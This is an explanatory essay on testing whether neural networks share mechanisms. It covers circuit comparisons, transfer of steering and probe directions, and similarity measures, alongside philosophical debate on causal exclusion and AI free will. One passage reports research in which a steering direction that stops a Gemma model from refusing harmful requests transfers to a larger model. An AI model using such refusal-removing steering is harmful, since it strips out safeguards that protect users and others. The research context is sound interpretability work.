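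Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect a shared algorithm without first describing it. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check how often a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If p₁ and p₂ are these frequencies for the two models, their congruence is

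1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

The congruence is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant than to the other model, and 1 if this is true only half the time, because the other model is then as good a match as the variant.

On the Mary and John task, average congruence was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. The method counted Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B as equivalent. These results agree with the circuit studies, but the families also differ in their training data, which alone could make their activations less alike. The method can detect a difference in algorithm, since it separated sorting from counting algorithms in small networks that Sun and Toneva built by hand.

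### Circuits that only look different

Two circuits can differ because the models differ or because the search for circuits is noisy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying the next token of a sequence that had appeared earlier. Within each model, they varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different connections, even between repeated searches on the same kind of token. But connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In every model with more than 70 million weights, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

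Interchange interventions supported the same conclusion, because activations from rare and common tokens could replace one another. The same procedure did find different circuits in small networks that used two mechanisms. So if a search finds different circuits in a small and a large model, that is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ until someone compares the difference with the one between two searches on the same model. Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem, because the features they find depend on the random seed.

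Model family may affect how concentrated a circuit is more than size does. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, starting with the most damaging, until 80% of the performance was gone. On the Mary and John task, this required removing two to five heads in Pythia but only one in Qwen2.5, at every size from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. On repeated random sequences, it required removing 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with two to six in Qwen2.5.

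Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some components. In the Qwen2.5 models, six or seven heads share each of these components, so removing one component can disable all of those heads, which is a larger change than removing one head from Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for the names and the critical head for recalling facts were both in the first layer, where they might supply something that nearly every task needs. These removals show that the models depend on those heads, but not that the heads carry out the name-finding algorithm.

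### The same answer by another route

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares architectures by training small models on the same task. The model reads pairs of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then one of the keys again, and must give the matching value. For "C", that is 3. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, while Mamba, a state space model, carries a running summary forward as it reads.

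The researchers changed the key in the list so the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original activations at one position at the start of the second layer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer in the widest models they trained.

| Intervention | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Change the key in the list | 4.8% | 4.9% |
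| Also restore the state at the value | 100.0% | 5.4% |
| Also restore the state at the final key | 4.3% | 90.3% |

By the second layer, the transformer has stored the key's identity at the value next to it, where the last position can look it up. By the same layer, Mamba has already moved the answer to the last position. So storing the key at the value is not a difference-making cause of the right answer if Mamba is among the alternatives. Size alone could also change where the information is held, since in one narrower Mamba model most of it was still at the key in the list.

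Further tests showed that Mamba does link keys to values, using a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. Mamba failed the task when the convolution could not use the previous token. The description "links each key to its value, then looks up the key" may therefore fit both architectures. On a harder version of the task, Mamba without its convolutions learned the transformer's two-layer method, so the architecture does not fully determine the mechanism.

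### Carrying a direction into another model

A more direct way to ask whether two models share a feature is to take its direction from one and use it in the other. Their activation spaces usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers fit a map between them. They run the same texts through models A and B, and find the matrices and constants that best satisfy

h_B ≈ P h_A + b and h_A ≈ Q h_B + c.

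Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. A steering direction v in A becomes Pv in B. The constant b drops out because v is a change in the state. A probe detects a feature by scoring activations along a direction w, and transferring it from A to B requires the reverse map. Its score in A is w·h_A ≈ w·(Q h_B + c), so the corresponding direction in B is Qᵀw.

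Steering directions found in one model often still work when transferred to a model of a different size in the same family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, mapped a direction that stops Gemma-2-2B from refusing harmful requests into the 9-billion-weight version, where it worked about as well as a direction found in the larger model itself. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar results in most cases for directions transferred from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights shortened the reasoning of every larger model tested, up to 235 billion weights, and reduced the passages expressing self-doubt. The researchers had to tune the steering strength for each model.

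*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports more uneven results. Directions that made Gemma-2-2B answer in a given language worked well in the 9B model for some languages and hardly at all for others. An average over languages would hide this difference. One feature in GPT-2 Small switched off a later attention head. When transferred to GPT-2 Medium, it still switched off one head but also activated another.

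Chen and colleagues also passed whole states between the two Gemma models. When they mapped the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back, the smaller model's loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.53, so the map had kept nearly all the information the smaller model uses. But when the larger model continued from the mapped activations, its loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 normally.

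Detecting a feature seems to transfer between model families better than changing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) mapped directions for truthfulness and sentiment between a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own. They did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss.

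Even in one model, the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the first of two neurons, and the same random noise affects both. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise, so (1, −1) is the best direction for detecting the feature. But the feature moves the state along (1, 0), and pushing along (1, −1) also lowers the second neuron, which the feature doesn't affect. Sadeghi and Becker found that pushing along the best probe for truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as pushing along the difference between the average true and average false states, when both pushes disturbed unrelated text equally.

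A failed attempt to transfer whole states supports the same point. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained networks to translate one model's state for a question into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated state was closer to the right state than to any of 19 others in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. But when the target model continued from the translated state, its text reflected the right question significantly more often than in a control for only one pair. The rate was 23.3% of 30 trials for that pair and zero for the other two.

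A steering direction that transfers well is good evidence that the later layers of both models respond similarly to the feature, but it does not show that the feature causes the behaviour in normal use. To test that, the experimenter would need to remove the feature in each model on inputs where it is normally present, and then replace its realizer with a different one.

### Similar representations are not enough

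Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learned from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests that if the hypothesis is true, larger models might also converge on similar mechanisms. That would make it easier to apply one circuit analysis to many models.

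The evidence comes from similarity measures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations, such as which pairs of inputs lie far apart. Mutual nearest-neighbour measures depend only on whether the inputs closest to a given input in one model are also closest to it in the other. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images and the ten nearest neighbours of each.

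*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size inflates similarity scores such as CKA. For two unrelated sets of activations, the chance level of CKA grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image went with which caption and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that correcting the maximum over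 layers can itself remove a global trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that models agree closely even on nearest neighbours. An image model and a text model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 samples, but 0.8% among 15 million. So the two models share broad categories but not finer structure. For example, in a small collection both may pick the only other picture of a car, but in a large one the image model finds a car in the same pose and the text model finds a caption about the same make.

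Another reason for caution is that untrained networks may score as more similar than trained networks that can do the same tasks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialized language models and 0.612 between trained ones.

The test would still be needed even with a perfect measure of similarity, because such a measure compares layers' activations and not how later layers use them. Suppose two networks have identical activations in the two-neuron layer from the French example, but later layers respond to the French score in the first network and only to the first neuron in the second. The two layers would be perfectly similar by any measure, yet replacing activations of 5 and 0 with 1 and 3 could change the second network's answer but not the first's.

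Low similarity doesn't prove that two models have different causes either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that models with very similar representations nearly always had similar accuracy, but models with similar accuracy often had quite different representations. Similarity measures count everything in a layer, including information irrelevant to the task. They are useful for finding layers worth comparing, but an experimenter still has to intervene in both models to test whether the causes are the same.

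### When the effect changes with size

A network with different weights is already far from the closest alternative to the actual network, and a larger model also differs in which questions it can answer. If the larger model behaves differently, the cause may be the new realizer or its ability to answer more questions.

Venkatesh's results on factual recall illustrate the problem. For each Pythia model, Venkatesh counted the heads whose removal destroyed 80% of the accuracy, first on all the facts the model knew and then on the 84 facts all three models knew.

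| Model | Facts it knew | Heads removed, its own facts | Heads removed, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 93 |

On the facts that all the models share, the number of heads that recall depends on falls and then rises again as models grow. When each model is tested on its own set of facts, the number seems to keep falling, but largely because the facts differ from model to model. Removing four heads from the largest model still leaves about 71 of its 357 facts, and these may be mostly the easy ones that the smaller models also knew.

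It is therefore better to run the test separately in each model, with that model's own alternatives, and then compare the verdicts. M must be defined the same way throughout, although its realizers will differ. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does something similar with vision-language models of 2 to 32 billion weights. It uses the same rule to search for heads separately in each model, then tests them on new examples.

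Researchers can hold the effect fixed in several ways. The simplest is to use only inputs on which every model gives the same answer before any intervention, as with the shared facts. Measuring damage as a share of each model's original preference also helps. In Venkatesh's name task, removing the most important head reduced the preference for the right name by 0.108 in Pythia-160M and by 0.250 in Pythia-6.9B. The larger model started with a stronger preference, so the shares are much closer, at 37% and 46%. For steering, researchers can adjust each push until it disturbs unrelated text by a fixed amount, as Sadeghi and Becker did within each model.

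The developers of the Pythia models saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training. As a further check, an experimenter could compare the finished small model with an earlier checkpoint of the large one that performs equally well on the task. If their circuits still differ, the difference in how well the finished models perform can't be the reason.

All of these methods restrict the comparison to what the smaller model can do. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks easy enough for small models, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. If only the large model can do a task, the small one has no matching effect to explain, so its circuits are not evidence about how the large model does it.

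## What a pass or a fail entitles one to say

Suppose a higher-level property M, actually realized by N, meets the presence and absence conditions for an effect B. If B still occurs when another realizer replaces N, List and Menzies conclude that M caused B and that N did not. Most of their critics agree that M caused B but argue that N can also be a cause. The dispute affects what an experimenter may write after a successful swap. "The network's exact activations did not cause its answer" sounds false to anyone who knows that a computer calculated the answer from those activations.

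### The case against the realizer

Kim could accept the result of every swap and still hold that N produced B. List and Menzies complain that neither Kim nor Anscombe explained production. They also consider a possible definition, which they attribute to Woodward, that one event produces another if the second would follow the first under a wide range of background conditions.

Their example of a man who takes a contraceptive pill shows why this definition fails. He will not become pregnant whether he is young or old, ill or well, but the pill is not the reason.

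The example defeats this definition but is less effective against the idea that N produced B. No process leads from the pill to the man's not being pregnant, but a chain of calculations leads from a layer's activations to the network's answer. A defender of production will say that this chain is what matters, though List and Menzies can still ask for an account of it that doesn't mention differences.

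List and Menzies argue for difference-making because it has clear conditions, is linked to controlled experiments, and is the central idea in several theories of causation and causal explanation. They also argue that to control an effect, someone needs to know what makes a difference to it.

The two-neuron layer, in which the French feature requires a score of at least 3, illustrates the point about control. A large change in the activations, from (5, 0) to (1, 3), leaves the network answering in French if later layers respond only to the score. A tiny change, from (5, 0) to (4.9, 0), lowers the score to 2.94 and removes the feature. One can therefore predict the answer from whether the feature is still present, but not from the mere fact that the exact activations have changed.

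This is a strong reason to look for M but a weaker reason to deny that N is a cause, because an experimenter can also control the answer by replacing N with a state that lacks the feature.

### If another poison would have done

In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell objects that the reasoning against N applies to most of the causes people mention. The account requires proportionality, meaning that a cause must be neither more general nor more specific than its effect requires. Ordinary causal claims rarely meet this standard. McDonnell gives these examples, among others:

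- Socrates' drinking hemlock caused him to die. But another poison would also have killed him, so drinking poison meets the absence condition and drinking hemlock doesn't.
- The dog's bark caused the baby to wake. But a slammed door or a backfiring car would also have woken the baby, so only "a loud noise" passes.

If List and Menzies are right, both claims are false, and so are many others like them. Philosophers call such a view an error theory because it implies that people are systematically mistaken about some subject.

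List and Menzies could reply that hemlock fails only if the closest worlds without hemlock contain another poison. If the jailer had no other poison, hemlock passes. McDonnell answers that they did not apply this standard to the pigeon example, where they don't specify what would have replaced crimson either. This is a fair complaint about their use of examples, but it has less force against an experimenter who lists the alternatives in advance, because the verdict on hemlock then depends on a stated choice. The experimenter must still apply the same rule to every case, and so accept that crimson caused the peck when no other red was available.

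One could also reply that the ordinary claims are false but acceptable, because people often give more detail than they need. McDonnell points out that List and Menzies offer no argument for this. The reply would also weaken their own position, since philosophers test theories of causation against ordinary judgements about examples, such as the judgement that redness rather than crimson caused the peck. If ordinary judgements about hemlock and barking dogs are mistaken, it is unclear why anyone should trust the one about redness.

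A milder version of proportionality would avoid the problem by saying only that, of several true causal claims, the proportional one is the most informative. Hemlock would then be a cause of Socrates' death. But crimson would also be a cause of the peck, and the firing pattern a cause of the monkey's reach, so M would no longer exclude N.

### Why the same experiment can show two causes

Woodward accepts this consequence. In a footnote that McDonnell quotes, he writes that he does not regard proportionality as necessary for causation, so there is no downward exclusion. On his theory, N causes B if some intervention on N would change B, even if many other interventions on N would not.

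Marras and Yli-Vakkuri show that, given this theory, the realizer of a cause is always a cause as well. Their argument runs as follows:

1. M causes B, so there is an intervention that removes M and thereby removes B.
2. Any realizer of M guarantees M. An intervention that removes M must therefore remove all its realizers, including N.
3. So there is an intervention that removes N and B together.
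4. On Woodward's theory, one such intervention is enough, so N causes B.

The same experiment can therefore support both causal claims. When an experimenter replaces the state for "keys" with the state for "key" and the model switches from "are" to "is", the replacement removes both the plural feature and the exact activations that realized it. List and Menzies count this result towards M's absence condition. For Woodward, it also shows that the exact activations are a cause. A later swap with "dogs" that leaves the answer unchanged can't refute this, because it shows only that some other changes to the activations make no difference.

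Step 3 changes M and N at once, which may seem to leave open which of them affected B. *Exclusion Excluded* explains why interventionists don't require a separate test for each. Variables in the same causal model must be independently settable. Nobody can set N to present and M to absent, so M and N can't appear in the same model. Each is a cause if some model correctly represents it as one, so one model can contain the feature and another the activations. Weslake concludes that the exclusion principle is false on the best interventionist theory, although he thinks the argument also reveals a weakness in that theory.

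Woodward's reading makes "the activations caused the answer" true too easily. Almost any answer will change under some replacement of a layer's activations, so the claim gives little information about how the network works. Realization-insensitivity still matters to Woodward because it helps show whether the higher-level or lower-level cause is more informative.

### Better explanations and true causes

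Weslake develops this idea into an alternative account of the pigeon example. He thinks that the target's being crimson caused the peck, but that "because it was red" explains it better, for three reasons. It says more about what the pigeon would have done if the target had been another colour. It applies to a wider range of situations. And it would have remained true under more changes to the actual situation, such as replacing crimson with scarlet.

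People expect a speaker to give the most informative explanation available. Saying that crimson caused the peck therefore suggests that scarlet would not have, and listeners reject that suggestion rather than the claim itself. Weslake observes that people are reluctant to say that crimson caused the peck, but don't seem inclined to call the claim false.

Weslake's main reason for keeping N as a cause comes from science. There is good evidence that every event with a cause has physical conditions that are causally sufficient for it, and he thinks that anything causally sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. He finds it hard to see what else could distinguish causal sufficiency from mere sufficiency under the laws of nature. On this view, a man's taking the birth control pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant but not causally sufficient, so List and Menzies' example doesn't refute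 his principle.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reach a similar conclusion by comparing causal claims that are all true. "The cause of lung cancer causes lung cancer" explains nothing. "Smoking causes lung cancer" explains more, but leaves out which changes in smoking would affect the disease, and by how much. A good explanation would supply an equation relating the two. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think the presence and absence conditions are plausible requirements for this kind of explanation, and that List and Menzies have mistaken them for requirements on causes.

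They make the same complaint about the "causal autonomy" that Menzies and List claim for higher-level properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Menzies and List cite as an ally, argued only that sciences such as psychology have their own explanations. He thought the properties in those explanations had their effects through physical mechanisms. A property can be distinct from its realizer and have different causal powers without being independent of it.

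In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a proposal that also gives both levels a role. They suggested that a higher-level property can "program for" an effect, meaning that its presence ensures that some lower-level state will bring the effect about. For example, the boiling of the water in a flask ensures that some molecule will hit the glass hard enough to crack it, and whichever molecule does so breaks the glass. Programming requires the effect to follow from M's various realizers, as List and Menzies' presence condition does when the innermost sphere includes them. But the particular realizer still brings the effect about, so a successful swap confirms that M programs for B, and N remains a cause.

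### Does physics lose its causes?

Downward exclusion also seems to conflict with the principle that led many philosophers to become physicalists, which is that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) begin from this principle in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*. If the intention caused the monkey's arm to move and the firing pattern did not, the movement appears to be a counterexample. Menzies accepted that if causes are difference-makers, some physical effects have no physical cause.

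He could still hold that every physical effect has a sufficient physical state. Bermúdez and Cahen ask whether the intention or that state, the firing pattern, then explains the movement, and they reject both answers. If the intention explains it, physics can't explain every physical event. If the firing pattern does, an explanation can cite something the event didn't depend on, since the arm would have moved with another pattern.

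Their remaining suggestion is that the relation between a mental cause and its effect is always realization-sensitive, so that the firing pattern counts as a cause too. But then the arm would stay still in all the nearest situations where a different firing pattern realized the intention. They think this would rule out the kind of multiple realization that made non-reductive physicalism attractive.

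However, the conflict arises only if the property that passes the test is not physical. In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Shapiro argues that a physical property passes the test along with the monkey's intention. All the firing patterns that realize the intention have the same average firing rates, and any change to a pattern that affects the reach must change those rates. Shapiro concludes that the rates are the real realizer. They are present whenever the intention is, so the intention does not exclude them.

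List and Menzies could answer that they had only claimed to exclude the exact pattern. But they would then be conceding that the test favours the coarser of two descriptions, and that the coarser description may itself be physical. This also removes much of Bermúdez and Cahen's worry, because the monkey's movement does have a physical difference-maker, a set of firing rates. Similarly, if the French feature passes the test, so does "a score of at least 3", which is a fact about the activations.

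The other half of Shapiro's argument concerns realizers that have no such property in common. Suppose that two different kinds of neuron could realize the intention. The intention excludes the actual kind only if the other kind would have taken over in its absence. Shapiro sees no reason to expect this takeover, which he compares to magic. This is a good objection to assuming that a substitute would appear in a brain. In a neural network, the experimenter can supply the substitute. Doing so shows how the later layers would respond to it, but not that the network would have produced it.

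Shapiro's own answer to Kim does not need multiple realization. Kim asked what is left for the provocativeness of a bullfighter's cape to cause, if the cape is provocative because it is red and the colour is enough to enrage the bull. Shapiro replies that testing for a further effect would require changing the provocativeness while keeping the colour the same. If the colour guarantees the provocativeness, nobody could carry out this test, so it cannot provide evidence that the higher-level property does nothing. This reply works even for a property with only one possible realizer, so a feature does not have to survive a realizer swap to be safe from Kim's argument.

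Shapiro is less convincing on sensitivity itself. On List and Menzies' definitions, a realization-sensitive relation is one in which M and N are both causes. Shapiro instead takes the sensitive case to be upward exclusion, in which only N is a cause. His example is a croupier whose type of hand movement makes no difference to where the ball lands, although the exact movement does. That type of movement fails the presence condition. Shapiro then finds it puzzling that M and N could ever both be causes, since their relation would have to be neither sensitive nor insensitive.

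### What people say about plants and rocks

Kim, List and Menzies, and McDonnell all appeal to what people ordinarily say about causes. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo put causal questions to non-philosophers. They used invented plants and rocks, called yorgis and kehlins, instead of mental properties, because some participants might not believe that the mind is physical.

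In the first experiment, 68 people read about one or the other. In the plant story, lizards that eat a plant called a yorgi get arteritis, a harmless condition in which small tears form in their arteries. In one version, yorgis had a single realizer, since all of them were made of heavy alpha-molecules, which crack the artery walls by bumping into them. In the other, some yorgis were made instead of sharp-edged beta-molecules, which cut the walls. In both versions, a lizard then ate a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and got arteritis. Participants had to choose whether the plant caused this because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules.

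The main analysis covered the 52 participants who agreed that a yorgi (or a kehlin) was nothing more than an assemblage of its molecules or particles. They clearly preferred the molecular answer when the kind had one realizer, but had no clear preference when it had two. The second realizer made them more willing to name the higher-level kind, whereas it should have made them less willing if people shared Kim's view.

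Participants in the first experiment could not choose both answers, so the second experiment, with 322 people, added that option. Blanchard and colleagues also varied the wording, asking different groups what "caused" the effect, what "made the difference" to it, or what "physically produced" it. In the third experiment, with 218 people, arteritis itself could take two forms. Alpha-molecules stretched the artery walls, and beta-molecules made tiny holes in them. Participants said what had caused the arteritis and what had caused the holes. The table gives the answers to the "caused" wording from participants who accepted that the higher-level kind was nothing more than its parts.

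| Effect to be explained | Realizers of the kind | Only the kind | Only the molecules or particles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arteritis or the rock's buzzing (second experiment) | One | 0% | 19.4% | 80.6% |
| Arteritis or the rock's buzzing (second experiment) | Two | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Arteritis (third experiment) | One | 4.8% | 23.8% | 71.4% |
| Arteritis (third experiment) | Two | 20.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% |
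| Holes in the artery walls (third experiment) | One | 0% | 19.0% | 81.0% |
| Holes in the artery walls (third experiment) | Two | 8.0% | 64.0% | 28.0% |

Most people accepted both causes of the general effect, even when the kind had two realizers. In the second experiment, under the "made the difference" wording, which is closest to List and Menzies' account, 54.8% chose both causes and 22.6% chose only the kind. Wording about physical production did not make people significantly more likely to choose only the molecules. A second realizer did raise the share who chose only the kind, the answer that agrees with List and Menzies. In the second experiment it multiplied the odds of that answer by about eight, but from a very low starting point.

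But when yorgis could also cause arteritis without making holes, most people said that only the molecules had caused the holes. Being a yorgi fails the presence condition for that effect. Being made of one particular molecule fails the absence condition for arteritis in general, but people still accepted it as a cause. Blanchard and colleagues infer that people may penalize a cause more for being insufficient than for being unnecessary.

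These results support McDonnell's claim that strict proportionality conflicts with ordinary judgement. They also fit Weslake's suggestion that people avoid overly specific causal claims without thinking them false. But if people simply prefer the more explanatory claim, they should have favoured the kind in the first experiment when it had two realizers, which they did not clearly do. The results also don't refute List and Menzies, whose case rests mainly on the scientific value of difference-making. Each kind had at most two realizers, and the mechanism of each was described in detail. Blanchard and colleagues say that people may be less inclined to name a realizer when there are many, as there are for any feature of a neural network.

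### Sentences for a results section

An experimenter can report a result without settling this dispute. List and Menzies, Woodward and Weslake can all agree about what would happen under each swap and disagree only about which of the swapped things to call causes. It is therefore safest to state what the answer depended on.

Take again the model that completes "The keys near the cabinet". Suppose the experimenter has confirmed the presence and absence conditions, and has then replaced the state for "keys" only with the most similar plural state, which comes from "locks". If the model still prefers "are", the experimenter may write:

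> "On this input, the model preferred 'are' because it represented the subject as plural. The preference did not depend on the exact activations at 'keys', since the model still preferred 'are' when they were replaced with those for 'locks'."

A pass does not entitle the experimenter to say that any plural noun would have produced the same answer, because realization-insensitivity requires only one alternative that does. The experimenter also should not add that the activations did not cause the answer, since that follows only if List and Menzies are right about causes.

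If all 46 of the other plural nouns leave the preference intact, a stronger claim is justified:

> "In this network and this sentence frame, 'are' stayed ahead of 'is' after all 46 swaps with other plural nouns and fell behind it after swaps with singular ones."

How far the result extends to untested nouns depends on how the experimenter chose the 46. If they are a random sample, a true failure rate above about 6.3% would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of such experiments, because 0.937⁴⁶ is about 0.05. If they are the 46 nouns most like "keys", no such estimate is possible. Either way, other token positions and other networks need separate tests.

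Shapiro's point about firing rates suggests a further check on whether "plural" is the right label. Every successful swap preserves both the plural subject and a high score on the experimenter's map, so the swaps can't distinguish the two. A noun such as "news", which looks plural but takes "is", might distinguish them. If "news" gets a high score and makes the model prefer "are", the map is tracking something closer to a final "s" than to plurality.

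When a test fails, the report should say which part failed. Suppose the state for "dogs" makes the model prefer "is":

> "Representing the subject as plural, as our map defines it, was not enough to make the model prefer 'are', because the preference reversed when we swapped in the state for 'dogs'."

The likely next step is to look for a narrower property that "keys" has and "dogs" lacks. Concluding that the exact activations for "keys" were the cause would be a mistake, because the preference would then have to disappear under all the nearest alternatives, and other nouns may well have preserved it.

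If instead the model still prefers "are" after a swap with "key", the absence condition has failed. The experimenter may then say that the preference did not depend on this representation in this run. The representation may still normally contribute, with a back-up taking over after the swap.

### Does an AI system control what it does?

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) applies the idea of higher-level causes to whole AI systems. He proposes looking for three things: intentional agency, the capacity to choose between alternative possibilities, and causal control over the resulting actions. A system can have all three even if its algorithm is deterministic and its behaviour is predictable. In the late 2024 draft, List asked whether viewing the system this way is indispensable for explanation, but in the August 2025 version he asks only whether there are good explanatory reasons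 to do so.

The causal control condition requires that a system's intentions cause its actions. List said in the Scientific American interview *Free Will Is Real* that he does not look for such control at the level of body and brain. Similarly, nobody should expect to find it in an AI system by inspecting single activations.

In their earlier paper *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies used realization-insensitivity to defend human freedom against a sceptic who says that our intentions do not cause our actions, because our brain states do. If an intention is a realization-insensitive cause of an action, the exact brain state that realizes it is not a difference-making cause, so the sceptic's rival explanation fails. One can give the same reply to someone who says that an AI system's activations, and not its goals, cause what it does.

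But the control condition does not need this reply, because a goal can be a difference-making cause whether or not its relation to the action is insensitive. Insensitivity matters only to someone who thinks that a second cause at a lower level would take control away from the system. On Woodward's view, the goal and the activations can both be causes, so the sceptic's argument lacks a premise it needs. List's test also fits Weslake's reading at least as well as it fits downward exclusion, since a successful swap is a good explanatory reason to mention the goal even if the activations are causes too.

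Neuroscience News reports that the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela examined two generative AI systems using ideas from List and Daniel Dennett, and concluded that generative AI meets all three of these conditions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List's view, notes that his framework allows a system to have free will without phenomenal consciousness, that is, even if there is nothing it is like to be that system. Anyone who thinks that free will requires experience will therefore reject the framework, whatever the results about realizers.

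For someone who accepts the framework, a realizer swap could provide evidence about whether a system's goal controls a particular action. The experimenter would identify different states that realize the goal, replace one with another, and check that the action stays the same. Replacing the goal with a different one should change the action. A pass would support only the condition of causal control. The plural feature can pass the same test, and nobody thinks it makes a network an agent.
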